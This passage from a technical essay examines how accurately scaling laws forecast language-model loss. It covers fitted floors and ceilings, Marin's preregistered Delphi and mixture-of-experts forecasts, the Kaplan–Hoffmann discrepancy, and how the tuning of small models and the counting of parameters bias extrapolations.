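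The forecasts still depend heavily on the curve's floor and ceiling. Every curve in the next table passes through the same two points, 0.53 for Llama-2-7B and 0.63 for Llama-2-13B. The logistic curve is a standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the last three rows change the limits of the published formula.

| Curve | Forecast for Gemma-2-2B | Forecast for Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.38 | 0.94 |
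| Straight line in log compute | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Logistic curve | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Ceiling of 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Floor of 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Floor of 0.32 and ceiling of 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| *Implied score* | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The forecasts for Gemma-2-27B range from 0.84 to an impossible 1.01, before any allowance for noise. The choice of curve alone can produce the whole error at large compute. The forecasts for Gemma-2-2B differ much less, and all are far too low.

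A ceiling of 0.85 makes the forecast for Gemma-2-27B almost perfect, but only because the ceiling was chosen when that model's score was already known. Nobody could have estimated it from the Llama-2 checkpoints, none of which scored above 0.68. A floor is easier to justify in advance because it follows from the number of answer options. But adding a floor without a ceiling makes the forecast for Gemma-2-27B worse, because the higher floor makes the curve rise more steeply between the two fitted points, and that steeper rise continues at larger compute.

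### The floor under the loss

Scaling laws for loss have a similar problem, because researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss E from models whose loss is still well above it.

Early fits left out the loss floor E, and *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* says this biased their exponents. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a wrong estimate of E can also distort the exponent.

An invented example shows how little the data may say about it. Suppose that the loss of a model family follows

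L = 1.70 + 0.60 × (C / 10^20)^(−0.15)

and that a researcher has trained models only between 3.2 × 10^19 and 3.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, a tenfold range. The table compares the true curve with three others. Each has a different floor, with the exponent adjusted so that the curve has the same height and slope at 10^20 FLOPs.

| Floor E | Exponent | 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
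| 0 | 0.039 | 2.75 | 2.406 | 2.199 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
| 1.50 | 0.113 | 2.84 | 2.411 | 2.203 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| **1.70 (true)** | 0.150 | 2.90 | 2.413 | 2.205 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 1.90 | 0.225 | 3.03 | 2.418 | 2.209 | 2.04 | 1.95 |

Within the fitting range, every curve stays within 0.007, or about 0.3%, of the true one. Choshen and colleagues cite differences ten times as large between models that are identical except for their random starting point. At 10^24 FLOPs, the curves predict losses from 1.60 to 1.95, and the curve without a floor predicts a loss below 1.70, which no model in this family could reach.

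An error in the fitted loss floor shifts the predicted loss in the same direction at both small and large compute. If the floor is too low, for example, both predictions are too low. A wrong floor is therefore an error in the curvature of the fit. When a loss forecast errs in opposite directions at small and large compute, the more likely cause is a wrong slope.

In a real fit, the two kinds of error are linked. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with synthetic training runs. Even when they treat the floor as known, the 90% band around their forecast widens with distance from the data, because the exponent is uncertain. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the uncertainty in the curve's slope and height.

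Lourie and colleagues found the same thing with real models. They trained small language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters under many different optimiser settings, drew separate samples of 128 runs, and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. They conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save money by using small models, because small models' losses are the furthest from levelling off.

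Uncertainty about the irreducible loss can change which architecture looks better for larger models. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Pre-norm normalises the signal before each processing step, and post-norm normalises it after. They fitted a law to each version at 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they trained. When each law had its own irreducible loss, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size. When the two laws had to share one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead.

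Both ways of fitting predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the data which was right. They preferred pre-norm partly because it performed better at scales near the data, where the laws are most reliable, and partly because good settings for it were easier to find.

Omitting the floor, or irreducible error, from the formula does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) tested formulas on models that link images with text, fitting each one only to runs below a chosen compute threshold. Formulas with an irreducible error term consistently had smaller errors than formulas without one. The forecasts also became less uncertain as the threshold rose and more runs entered the fit.

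## How far ahead can training loss be predicted when the recipe stays the same?

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, fitted a scaling law to models trained with up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. It then used the law to forecast the final loss of a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs, about 300 times as much compute. Marin published the forecast before the result was known, and it was within 0.2% of the measured loss (Held and the Marin community, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, 2026).

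### The Delphi suite

The models are part of Delphi. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of them, Delphi consists of a recipe that turns any compute budget into a full model configuration, models trained with that recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, and a scaling law for predicting the larger models from the smaller ones.

Marin used an IsoFLOP design. For each compute budget, it trained several models of different sizes, with fewer tokens for the larger ones so that every model used the same compute. Plotting loss against size gives a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the U is the compute-optimal model for that budget. Finding the bottom requires some models that are clearly too large or too small. The model with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion training tokens is one of the oversized ones. At 25 tokens per parameter,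 the ratio in Marin's largest run, the same budget would train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens.

The table compares this model with the one whose loss Marin forecast, using the configuration in Marin's *About Delphi*. The last row gives the part of the learning-rate rule that depends on training length.

| | Model at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | Forecast model at 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
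| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 25.0 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.0 billion | 628 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.0 | 25 |
| Layers | 33 | 51 |
| Width (numbers per token in each layer) | 3,328 | 5,376 |
| Tokens per training step | 131,000 | 8.4 million |
| Training steps | 53,131 | 74,883 |
| Learning-rate multiplier for training length | 0.74 | 0.19 |

"The same recipe" therefore means the same rule for choosing settings, though the settings themselves change with scale. The larger model processes 64 times as many tokens per step, and its learning rate is lower because it trains for longer. To adjust for training length, the rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The forecast model trains on 628 billion tokens, so the multiplier is (2.5/628)^0.3, or about 0.19.

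Other choices reduce the number of settings that could go wrong as models grow. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and have to choose its strength. Marin's optimiser, AdamH, has no weight decay to tune because it holds each main weight matrix at the overall size it had when training began. The two models in the table also have nearly the same proportions, with a width just over 100 times the number of layers. All the models are trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of every run. Loss drops as the learning rate falls, so a run measured before that drop would look worse than a finished one with the same compute.

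Marin also trained compute-optimal models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs and kept them out of the fit. These models help show whether the forecast error grows steadily with distance from the fitted range or appears only in the largest run. Marin trained the held-out models from several random starting points, so the forecast error can be compared with ordinary variation between runs.

### How impressive is an error of 0.2%?

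Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small percentage error may be less impressive than it sounds. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a compute-optimal loss of about 2.46 at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and 2.00 at 10^23. Delphi's constants will differ, but the proportions should be similar. An error of 0.2% is then about 0.004, while the loss falls by about 0.45 between the two budgets. Assuming no improvement at all would give an error of 23%.

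A more reasonable simple forecast draws a straight line on logarithmic axes through the losses at 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, which are 3.25 and 2.46 under the same constants. The line predicts a loss of 1.73 at 10^23 FLOPs, about 14% too low, because it doesn't level off toward a minimum loss. Predicting within 0.2% requires a good estimate of how quickly the curve flattens, which is hard to get from small models.

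Delphi's wide fitting range helps limit the error in its predictions. Its budgets run from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, a factor of 100. If we fitted a straight line to only the two ends of that range, the standard error at 10^23 FLOPs would be 2.6 times the random error at each end, compared with 6.2 times for the Llama-2 fit at Gemma-2-27B. Estimating a loss floor increases this amplification, and including budgets between the two ends reduces it slightly.

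Amplified 2.6 times, random errors of about 0.1% in the fitted losses would become a forecast error of more than 0.2%. Either Marin was lucky, or Delphi runs vary far less than the 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite for different random starting points. Such low variation is plausible with a controlled recipe, but one forecast isn't enough to rule out luck.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the models trained with the most compute from a scaling-law fit and see how the predictions at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs change. The fit is to the Delphi models' loss on mathematics in midtraining, a later stage of training that uses a more specialised data mixture. Removing the largest models makes the predictions worse, and the fit breaks down as the range shrinks further.

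The same page also describes an attempt to predict a run's final loss from its early part. This is easier in one respect, because the forecaster has already seen some of the run, whereas Delphi's main forecast had to rely on other, smaller models.

The 0.2% applies to compute-optimal training. Marin separately measures the penalty for leaving the optimum. Marin also uses Delphi to forecast benchmark scores, but that requires a second fitted curve.

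### A forecast for a mixture-of-experts model

Marin then made a forecast for a different architecture, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides part of its network into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for each token, and Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

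The usual compute estimate must include only the active parameters. With 16 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOPs is enough to train on about a trillion tokens. Using all 129 billion parameters would overstate the compute for that many tokens by a factor of eight and put the model in the wrong place on the curve.

The run had finished by late May 2026. According to an automatically written summary on Backlist, a site that ranks posts about AI, Marin beat the forecast. If so, the law predicted too high a loss, and how accurate it was depends on the size of the gap. A loss of 2.248 would be 0.2% below the forecast, and a loss of 2.10 would be 7% below it. Only the first would suggest that the method works as well for mixture-of-experts models as it did for Delphi.

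### Other successful forecasts

A particle physics test from July 2026 suggests that such accuracy isn't limited to text. Its largest error in loss was 0.66% across five held-out models, which used up to 113 times the fitted compute. That is over three times Delphi's error at a shorter distance, but it is the worst of five results, so it is a better guide to how bad a forecast might be. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the same percentage error matters more when most of the loss is irreducible.

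OpenAI had reported a longer extrapolation in 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* fitted a compute-only law with a floor to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of that run's results. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. This code is a good test text because nobody outside the company had seen it, so copies are unlikely to have slipped into the training set.

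OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate, and the plotted curve passes very close to GPT-4's result. But OpenAI published the forecast only after GPT-4 was trained and did not disclose the training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. Readers also could not tell whether OpenAI had made similar forecasts that failed. Marin's preregistered forecast is better evidence in this respect, although it extrapolated less far.

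Gadre and colleagues made their data and models public, and extrapolated in two directions at once: to more compute and to more over-training. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. From experiments that took 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of two large runs:

- a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter and about compute-optimal
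- a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, which is about 640 tokens per parameter, or 32 times the compute-optimal ratio.

The two runs used similar amounts of compute, about 5.7 × 10^21 and 7.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. A compute-only law would predict a slightly lower loss for the second. To account for over-training, Gadre and colleagues started from the Chinchilla form and assumed that its two exponents, α and β, are equal. Writing M for the number of tokens per parameter, we can replace N with √(C/6M) and D with √(CM/6), which gives

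L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half the shared exponent, and a and b absorb the other constants. For any fixed M, the bracket is just a number, so this is the familiar compute-only law. Over-training raises the curve but leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged.

Researchers can measure the over-training penalty on small models, which takes little compute, and apply it to large ones. With η = 0.15, close to the value that Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply, training on 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter raises the reducible part of the loss by about 14%, which is equivalent to dividing compute by about 2.4. If the exponents α and β differ, the penalty changes with scale and the formula gradually becomes less accurate.

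### When the fit drifts

Some fits within a single recipe extrapolate less well. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), Xiao found fits that drifted from the measured losses when extrapolated by factors of 10 and 30, much smaller factors than Marin's. The fits also mispredicted the scale at which one training method overtakes another.

A steady drift of the measured losses away from the fitted curve is more worrying than random scatter around it. If the errors are random, more runs will improve the fit. Drift means that the curve has the wrong slope, floor or shape, or that something about the models has changed with scale, such as how well their hyperparameters are tuned, and more runs at the same small scales won't fix that.

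Xiao's result is compatible with Delphi. Marin designed a recipe so that its models would follow a predictable curve, and showed that they did, but other training methods may not produce one. Keeping the recipe fixed removes one source of error, but the rules inside the recipe may still work better at some scales than at others.

### What an error in loss means in compute

To judge a loss that is 0.2% higher than forecast, we can calculate how much less compute would have produced the same loss if the law had been right. We can apply this to a compute-optimal model trained with 10^23 FLOPs, again using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

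1. The predicted loss is 2.005. The floor is 1.69, so the reducible part is 0.315.
2. An error of 0.2% is 0.004, which is 1.3% of the reducible part.
3. The reducible part shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154). To make it 1.3% larger, we must multiply the compute by 1.013^(−1/0.154), or about 0.92.

A model whose loss exceeded the forecast by this much would therefore perform as if the developer had trained it with about 8% less compute, or 9.2 × 10^22 FLOPs instead of 10^23. By the same calculation, a loss 1% above the forecast corresponds to training with about a third less compute, and a loss 3.5% above it corresponds to training with almost three-quarters less.

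The change in compute equivalent to a given error in loss depends on the scaling law's floor, or irreducible loss. With no floor and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 0.2% error in loss would be equivalent to only about a 4% change in compute. Two laws can predict the same loss for a model but give compute equivalents for the same error that differ by a factor of two.

An 8% error hardly matters when deciding whether to pay for a large run, but it can matter when choosing between two ways of training the model, because the difference between them may be no larger than the error. Companies use scaling experiments for such choices. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling-focused framework" for decisions about pretraining.

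Suppose method A has a loss 0.010 lower than method B at 10^21 FLOPs, and its advantage shrinks by 0.005 with every tenfold increase in compute. The two methods have the same loss at 10^23 FLOPs, and B is better beyond that. Now suppose the scaling law fitted to B predicts a loss 0.004 too high at every scale, an error of about 0.2%, while the law for A is exactly right. A's advantage at 10^21 FLOPs then appears to be 0.014, which takes 2.8 tenfold increases in compute to disappear. The predicted crossover moves to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than six times the true value.

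A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOPs would wrongly choose method A over B. The mistake would be small at first, since B's loss is only about 0.002 lower at that scale, equivalent to about 6% of the compute. It would grow if the developer kept using A for later, larger models.

In general, the error in the crossover, measured in orders of magnitude, equals the error in the predicted difference between the two curves divided by the rate at which that difference changes. When the curves are almost parallel, that rate is small, so even a tiny error in the predicted difference moves the crossover a long way. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers had this problem.

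Errors that affect both methods equally don't affect the comparison. If both laws predict a loss 1% too high, the predicted order may still be right. Testing two methods on the same data, at the same budgets and from the same random starting points therefore helps, because some of the errors cancel. We can't tell from a good forecast for one method alone, like Delphi's, how well the same procedure would rank two similar methods.

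### Comparing losses between developers

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss loss as a possible basis for limits on AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to compare developers. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. OpenAI published its pretraining losses with the proposal, and Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. Both sets of figures show how loss changes when the recipe changes.

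OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Extending the earlier line would have given a predicted loss about 0.1 too high by late November 2026. Losses on this test are below 1, so that is an error of more than 10%, compared with Marin's 0.2%. Unlike a scaling law, a line through release dates combines increases in compute with changes in architecture, data and training methods, so it fails if any of them speeds up. We can't tell from dates and losses alone whether the same models still fall close to a curve fitted to compute or whether a better recipe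 moved them off it.

Outsiders need to know a model's training compute to apply a scaling law, and they often have to guess it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOPs, far less than outside estimates had assumed. Even if Hoffmann and colleagues' law were perfect, a forecaster who assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOPs for a model that used 10^26 would predict a loss about 0.9% too low, an error more than four times Delphi's.

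Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. According to Faisal, Kaplan cautions that the curve can be compared with OpenAI's only in shape, not in height, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

The units alone can make a large difference to the reported loss. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one splits it into tokens that average 4.5 bytes and the other into tokens that average 4.0 bytes. If the first has a loss of 2.25 per token, the second has a loss of 2.00, because it spreads the same total loss over more tokens. This 11% difference comes entirely from how the models split the text. Dividing each loss by the average number of bytes per token removes it, giving 0.50 per byte for both. The per-byte losses are comparable only if both developers use the same text. Source code is usually more predictable than prose,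 and a company's models may predict its own code better than a competitor's models would.

In the published figures, models with almost the same pretraining loss also differ in capability once training is finished. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have pretraining losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but that their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores 137. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would therefore have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores higher on the index.

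A developer could also make its model's loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could avoid using the letter "Z". It would then have a very high loss on ordinary text, because it would assign almost no probability to any token containing that letter. Scaling-law predictions rely on developers trying to minimise loss, which they might not do under a limit on pre-training perplexity.

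According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the loss floor. This makes it hard to say how much a given improvement in loss is worth. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, reducing the loss by 0.01 takes about 23% more compute for a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs, but about 87% more for one trained with 10^26, because the second model is much closer to the floor.

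## What goes wrong at the small end of the compute range?

Small models often deviate from the trend that larger ones follow. Their losses can be too high because the training settings suit bigger models, and their compute can look too low because of how researchers count parameters. Both errors shrink as models grow, so they change the slope of a fitted law as well as its height.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

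The best-known case is the disagreement over how to split compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's gives 3.2 times as many of each.

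The two rules nearly agree at small compute, but the gap widens as compute grows. At 8.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule recommends 1.3 billion parameters, about 1.5 times the 0.85 billion given by Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule recommends about 820 billion parameters, roughly 12 times Chinchilla's actual 70 billion, and about 120 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

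Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues. Two studies from 2024 instead traced most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues measured and trained their small models.

### Which parameters count

Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both N and C. An embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and small models need nearly as many rows as large ones, so the table makes up much more of a small model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a simple relation to Hoffmann's model sizes:

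total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding parameters.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
| 70 billion | 196 million | 0.3% |

Kaplan's models ran from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, which covers almost the whole change.

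Between the first two rows, total parameters rise by a factor of 3.5, from 5.7 to 20 million, and under Hoffmann's rule tokens should rise by the same factor. But non-embedding parameters rise by a factor of 10, so non-embedding compute rises by a factor of 35. Counting only non-embedding parameters would therefore give an exponent of log 10 / log 35, or 0.65, for models that follow a rule with an exponent of 0.50. Searching for the best model at each level of non-embedding compute raises the exponent further. When Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's law over Kaplan's range of sizes and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with Besiroglu's.

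A check with five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters gave an exponent of 0.49 with embedding parameters counted and 0.74 without them.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of error more generally by altering the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and refitting the law. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the size exponent α almost unchanged, because the constant A absorbed the factor. Adding the same number to every count did change α, because it altered small models' counts by a larger proportion. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model's count but hardly changes the largest model's, which is about 16 billion. As the number added increased from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the fitted floor from 1.57 to 1.90.

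Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Hoffmann's main results are robust, since the ambiguity in the published parameter counts is at most about 15% and barely affects them. Hoffmann's models had at least 42 million parameters, so this finding is less reassuring for laws fitted to smaller models, where an embedding table can have more parameters than the rest of the network.

### Warm-up and tuning

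In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Results on a second collection were similar.

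| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because it corresponds to Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to 0.73 to correct for their large batches.

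The output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding table, but it requires substantial computation, while the table only requires lookups. Leaving it out understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. A model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens at Hoffmann's ratio, so it would finish training less than a tenth of the way through warm-up. Small models therefore did best with far more tokens than they should have needed, because they had to get past this phase. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

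The batch size caused a similar problem. Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the same 5-million-parameter model would update its weights only about 190 times. For the last row of the table, Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in small models and fitted rules for how both change with model size. They also had to adjust β₂, which controls how long the optimiser averages over past gradients, because small batches give noisier gradients.

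Hoffmann's own explanation, learning-rate decay, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with no decay at all.

The corrected law, fitted to training runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, predicts a best model size for Chinchilla's compute that is within 15% of Chinchilla's real size. This extrapolates compute by a factor of about 23,000. But Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size using their own scaling laws, so the match is between two fitted laws, which is weaker evidence than a match with a measured optimum.

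The same faults distort the loss. At the lowest budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each reduced the loss by up to 0.5, but at the highest budgets they made little difference. A power law with a floor extrapolated well only when fitted to the tuned models. Porian and colleagues tested that fit by training a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, about three times the largest budget in the fit. The model's loss of 2.943 matched the predicted trend.

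### How much tuning do small models need?

Lourie and colleagues tested how far down a scaling law holds if the models are tuned thoroughly. They fitted the Chinchilla form to their four smallest model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to decide on the method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. The test models were 8 times as large as the largest models in the fit and trained on 8 times as many tokens, so they used about 64 times the compute.

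For each model size, they drew seven training settings at random: batch size, learning rate, two optimiser constants, warm-up length, weight decay and a constant in the encoding of word positions. They tried more than 800 combinations of settings at each of the four small sizes, and 64 at the largest. They then fitted the law to the lowest loss they found for each size and training length.

The quality of the law depended mainly on how many combinations went into it:

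| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but extrapolates weakly |
| 256 | Accurate law |

With the full search, the average error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character (the loss in base-two logarithms, averaged over characters instead of tokens).

This happens because good settings are rarer in small models. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including at least one of these combinations at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. With 64 tries, the chance exceeds 99% at both sizes. But 0.1 bits is more than 20 times the error of the final law, which helps to explain why 64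 tries still gave an imprecise law.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, which is roughly the number of independent ways the settings can be wrong near the optimum. This number falls to about one as models grow. In their analysis, which ignores random variation between runs, a search that needs 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters needs about 14 tries with one and about 860 with three.

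Such a search is practical because the models are small. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, and training a billion-parameter model once takes as much compute as training the smaller one 65,536 times.

Two other choices mattered less, since a recognisable law appeared without either. Tuning separately for each training length halved the squared error on the test models, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. The large effect of decay on this error is consistent with the finding that decay hardly affects the best model size. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, decay lowered the loss more at larger compute, so leaving it out can bend the loss curve while barely changing the best model size.

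The way parameters are counted affects the predicted best model size more than the predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues predicted loss and got a reasonable law with each of six ways of counting. That seems harder to reconcile with Pearce and Song, but the fitted constants can compensate for much of a change in the count over a modest extrapolation. Li and colleagues found that leaving the embeddings out of N substantially changed the laws they fitted to Porian's models, and that the difference grew at larger scales.

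### Are models below 100 million parameters too small?

Lourie and colleagues want to overturn the conclusion that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. They cite the survey by Li and colleagues as evidence for that conclusion. Li and colleagues tested it directly by training models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, then refitting the law using only those up to about 100 million. The predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed a great deal.

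The two results can both be right. Near the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, the loss changes little, so a law can predict the loss accurately and still get the best split wrong. The tuning also differed. Li and colleagues searched over learning rates, but they ran nothing like a random search of hundreds of hyperparameter combinations at each size. The best learning rate was four times as high for their 12-million-parameter models as for their billion-parameter models, and using one rate for every size changed the fitted law dramatically.

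The 268-million-parameter models in Lourie's experiment used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, which is inside the range that Marin used to fit the Delphi law. The experiment shows that very small models can follow a scaling law, but not that they are enough to forecast a run of 10^23 FLOPs. Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating that far from models this small.

### Which way does the forecast err?

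If small models are badly tuned, their losses are too high and the fitted curve falls too steeply. The extended curve then predicts too low a loss for large models. In the four-scale example from Lourie and colleagues, where the smallest scale has a weight of −0.5, a loss 1% too high at that scale lowers the forecast loss by about 0.5%.

This reasoning assumes that the researcher fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, either with no floor or with a known one. If the floor also has to be estimated, the error can go in the opposite direction. Suppose a researcher trains models from the invented family described earlier, whose loss follows 1.70 + 0.60 × (C / 10^20)^(−0.15), at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. Poor tuning raises the smallest model's loss from 2.90 to 3.00. The table shows the forecasts for 10^23 FLOPs, where the true loss is 1.91.

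| Formula | All models well tuned | Smallest model badly tuned |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Floor fixed at its true value | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Floor estimated from the data | 1.91 | 2.05 |

Bad tuning of the small models makes the forecast loss slightly too low if the floor is fixed, but 0.13 too high if the floor is estimated. In the second case, the extra loss at the small end makes the curve seem to drop quickly and then level off, so the fit puts the floor at 2.00 instead of 1.70. Bad tuning alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low.

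Undercounting compute has the opposite effect on the slope. If a small model used more compute than the researcher recorded, its loss looks too good for the recorded compute, and the fitted line is too flat. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, this error almost exactly offset the effect of poor tuning, so the curve of loss against compute nearly matched the fully corrected one. They suggest this may be a coincidence.

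Both errors raised the exponent for the recommended model size, so they did not cancel there. A loss curve can therefore look right even when the model size recommended from the same runs is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Small models that beat the trend

Small models can also do better than expected. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 models with 10 to 500 million parameters to find good settings for their scaling study. The best models trained with 5.2 × 10^16 to 5.2 × 10^17 FLOPs had losses below the trend through the others. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that range corresponds to models with about 21 to 66 million parameters.

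The likely cause was again the number of training steps. Gadre and colleagues tried only batch sizes that were powers of two, so the number of steps jumped between neighbouring models. The models that beat the trend had taken more steps than their neighbours. Gadre and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues' results also have a bump, but in that one the models did worse than the trend.

Gadre and colleagues left unusually good models near the bottom of the compute range out of their fit. With a fixed loss floor, including them would have flattened the fitted line and made the forecasts for large models too pessimistic. They instead fitted the law to four small configurations that followed the overall trend, and it predicted the loss of both their large runs to within 0.7%.

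That is a good result, but the exclusion weakens it as a test of extrapolation. The researchers dropped the models because they didn't fit the trend, and explained the mismatch afterwards. A forecaster who had trained only models in the excluded range would not have seen that trend, and so would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Runs with too little data

Even with perfect tuning, the Chinchilla form must fail for small enough runs. Its data penalty, B/D^β, grows without limit as the number of training tokens D approaches zero, but the loss of a model that has learned nothing can be finite. Such a model can give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 its loss is then the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.4.

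With Hoffmann's constants, and ignoring the penalty for limited parameters, the predicted loss exceeds that point (10.4) for any run of fewer than about 760,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, it is about 59. With Besiroglu's constants, as Pearce and Song give them, the predicted loss exceeds 10.4 below about 3.4 million tokens. The parameter penalty has the same flaw, since it goes to infinity as the number of parameters approaches zero.

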